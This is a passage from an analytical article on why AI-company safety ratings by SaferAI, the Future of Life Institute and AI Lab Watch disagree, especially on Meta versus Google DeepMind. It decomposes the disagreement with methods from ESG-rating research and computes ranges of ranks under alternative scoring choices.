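Meta also led Google DeepMind for almost entirely different reasons in the two assessments, by two points in July 2025 and by one in the later paper. The July 2025 sheets, which use SaferAI's criteria and probably SaferAI's own scores, give Meta 33% for risk identification and Google DeepMind 17%, according to the Future of Life Institute. That 16-point gap was worth 4 points overall. Google DeepMind scored slightly higher on governance, with 16% to Meta's 15%. Both companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments or shortly before, and the scorers may also have read the same passages differently.

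### What the other two raters count

AI Lab Watch gives points for what companies have done or published about extreme risks, in seven categories. These are Stein-Perlman's scores from 13 July 2025, with the number of points that each category adds to Google DeepMind's lead:

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
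| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Total | 100% | 21% | 5% | 16.4 |

Risk assessment and safety research account for 70% of the gap. SaferAI doesn't count the tests or the research. A later copy of the site appears to lower Google DeepMind's research score to 52%, which would explain the 20% that Stelling and colleagues cite.

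Stein-Perlman's weights have little effect on the result. With equal weights, Google DeepMind would score 20.1% and Meta 4.4%. Google DeepMind is ahead in all seven of his categories and all six of FLI's domains, so neither rater could put Meta ahead by changing the weights.

Some disagreement remains even where raters cover the same subject. Using SaferAI's criterion, Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind and Meta 75% each for describing the security they would need at different levels of danger. Stein-Perlman gave them 5% and 0% for security because he asked whether they were preparing to meet a much harder target, protecting their models from the most capable state hackers.

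The Safety Frameworks domain of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) index allows a cleaner comparison because it uses SaferAI's criteria with different graders. In Summer 2025, FLI's panel gave both Google DeepMind and Meta a D+ in that domain, and SaferAI also scored them almost equally. Google DeepMind still scored 0.70 higher overall, and the biggest difference was in Information Sharing, where it got a B and Meta got a D. In Summer 2026, the panel also put Google DeepMind ahead on frameworks, but only slightly, with a C to Meta's C-.

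The Future of Life Institute's panel and SaferAI disagree about quality. In the *AI Safety Index Report* (winter 2025), the panel credited Meta with having the only thresholds based on outcomes, but criticized it for setting the trigger for safeguards too high. SaferAI doesn't deduct points for setting thresholds too high.

### Splitting a disagreement into three parts

Researchers who study ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct have a method for this problem. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that sell such ratings to investors. The agencies' scores had an average correlation of 0.54, whereas the credit ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's have a correlation of 0.92. Berg and colleagues separated three sources of disagreement:

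- Scope: one agency rates a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- Measurement: both agencies rate a subject but use different evidence for it. One might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by lawsuits.
- Weight: the agencies agree about the facts but not about how much each one matters.

They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 shared categories and estimated the weights statistically. For raters *a* and *b*, the difference between their scores for a company is then the sum of

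$$\text{scope} = \sum_{a\text{ only}} w_{aj}x_{aj} - \sum_{b\text{ only}} w_{bj}x_{bj}$$

$$\text{measurement} = \sum_{\text{both}} w^*_j\,(x_{aj} - x_{bj})$$

$$\text{weight} = \sum_{\text{both}} \big[x_{aj}(w_{aj} - w^*_j) - x_{bj}(w_{bj} - w^*_j)\big]$$

Here *x<sub>aj</sub>* is rater *a*'s score in category *j*, *w<sub>aj</sub>* is the weight it gives that category, and *w\*<sub>j</sub>* is a common weight applied to both raters. Berg and colleagues found that measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. They also found a rater effect, in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in individual categories.

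The same formulas apply to Meta and Google DeepMind if *x* is Google DeepMind's lead over Meta. On a scale where an A+ is 100, FLI's Summer 2026 scores put Google DeepMind 16 points ahead. SaferAI has it 0.75 behind, so the two raters disagree by about 16.8 points. The only category they share is safety frameworks, where FLI gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, a lead of about 7 points. FLI gives that domain a sixth of the weight, so it adds 1.2 points to Google DeepMind's overall lead. The remaining 14.9 points of the lead come from the other five domains, which SaferAI doesn't grade.

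Scope therefore accounts for about 89% of the disagreement, though the share could be anywhere from 82% to 96% depending on the exact averages behind the letter grades. Measurement and weight make up the rest and partly cancel out. At a common weight halfway between FLI's one-sixth and SaferAI's 100%, measurement adds 4.5 points and weight subtracts 2.6.

Measurement matters much less here than in the study by Berg and colleagues, mainly because SaferAI deliberately rates only one kind of document. Comparing FLI with AI Lab Watch might give a result closer to that study's, since both raters cover testing, research and disclosure. That would first require sorting FLI's 37 indicators and AI Lab Watch's criteria into shared categories. Comparing the weights would be easier because both raters publish theirs, except for the weights FLI's reviewers use within a domain.

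### SaferAI against its own earlier scores

SaferAI's July 2025 round provides a second test, because it was the first to leave out system cards and research papers. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores fell, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish a lot of safety research, so the narrower scope is the obvious explanation for their lower scores.

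Several other parts of the method changed at the same time, however. According to its account of the 2024 round, SaferAI used a scale from 0 to 5 and three dimensions: risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. It left out governance because good governance improves everything else, so scoring it separately might count the same strength twice. By July 2025, scores were percentages and governance made up a quarter of the total.

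Adding governance raised Anthropic's score and lowered Google DeepMind's. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 48% for governance and 35% overall, so its other three dimensions must have averaged about 31%. Since governance raised its overall score by about 4 points, something else lowered it by more than the published fall. Google DeepMind scored 16% for governance and 20% overall, so governance lowered its overall score by about a point.

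The frameworks had changed too. SaferAI's 2024 scores didn't yet include an update to Anthropic's policy, and its 2025 scores were based on a version newer than that update. OpenAI published a new framework in April 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. That may be why OpenAI's score didn't fall even though it lost the credit for its system cards.

SaferAI could isolate the effect of scope by taking its 2024 assessment and removing every point that a company earned from a system card or research paper. The companies, criteria and scale would stay the same, so any difference between the two sets of scores would come from scope alone.

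### Publishing a range of ranks

Changing one choice at a time, as with reweighting FLI's domains or moving its letter cut-offs, can miss what happens when several choices change together. Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola proposed a remedy in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques as Tools for the Quality Assessment of Composite Indicators* (2005), which they tried out on the United Nations' technology achievement index. It has four steps:

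1. List the choices behind the score, such as the weights, the formula and the treatment of missing data, with the reasonable alternatives for each.
2. Pick one alternative for every choice at random, and recompute all the scores and ranks.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Report the range of ranks that each company received.

SaferAI's published scores are detailed enough for a small test of how much a company's rank depends on the method. A reader can use all four dimensions or leave out any one, and combine the scores with an ordinary average or a geometric mean. This gives ten combinations, few enough to calculate them all.

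| Company | Published rank | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 (tied) | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Microsoft | 6 (tied) | 4 | 9 |
| Amazon | 6 (tied) | 6 | 7 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all ten combinations, with Anthropic first in six. Meta ranks above Google DeepMind in six, below it in three and level with it in one. Microsoft and Amazon both have a published score of 18%, but Amazon's rank hardly changes across the combinations, while Microsoft's ranges from fourth to ninth.

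Saisana and colleagues add a second calculation, sensitivity analysis, to find out which choice causes the variation:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[R \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

*R* is the company's rank and *X<sub>i</sub>* is one of the choices. The numerator is the variance of the average ranks under each alternative for that choice, and the denominator is the variance of the rank over all combinations. For Google DeepMind, the choice of dimensions accounts for about 98% of the variation. The choice of formula accounts for none by itself, because the average rank is 5 under both formulas. Debate over Google DeepMind's place in SaferAI's table should therefore focus on which dimensions to include, not on the formula.

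These ranges depend on which alternatives the analyst allows. Omitting governance is a fair alternative to test because SaferAI did so itself in 2024. Dropping a whole dimension is still a drastic change, and a critic could object that nobody who takes risk management seriously would ignore governance. A rater could abuse this freedom by adding eccentric alternatives until every company's range overlapped, or by allowing so few that its own ranking looked certain. Raters should therefore publish their list of alternatives with a reason for each, ideally before they calculate the scores.

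The ten combinations also don't vary the evidence rule or the scorers' judgment, and varying those could only widen the ranges. Including FLI's five other domains would change the comparison between Meta and Google DeepMind much more than any choice in the table does.

None of the four main raters appears to publish a range of ranks for each company, although the OECD handbook, which Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola helped to write, lists uncertainty analysis among its ten steps for building an index. SaferAI publishes its weights and all 780 scores, so anyone can run this analysis on its ratings. For AI Lab Watch, an outsider can vary the category weights and the formula.

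Only the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could do a full analysis of its index, because it keeps its reviewers' grades confidential. It could recompute the ranking with each reviewer left out in turn and with different domain weights, and print the best and worst rank beside each company's grade, without revealing who gave which grade. The ranges would almost certainly overlap for companies with the closest scores, such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart.
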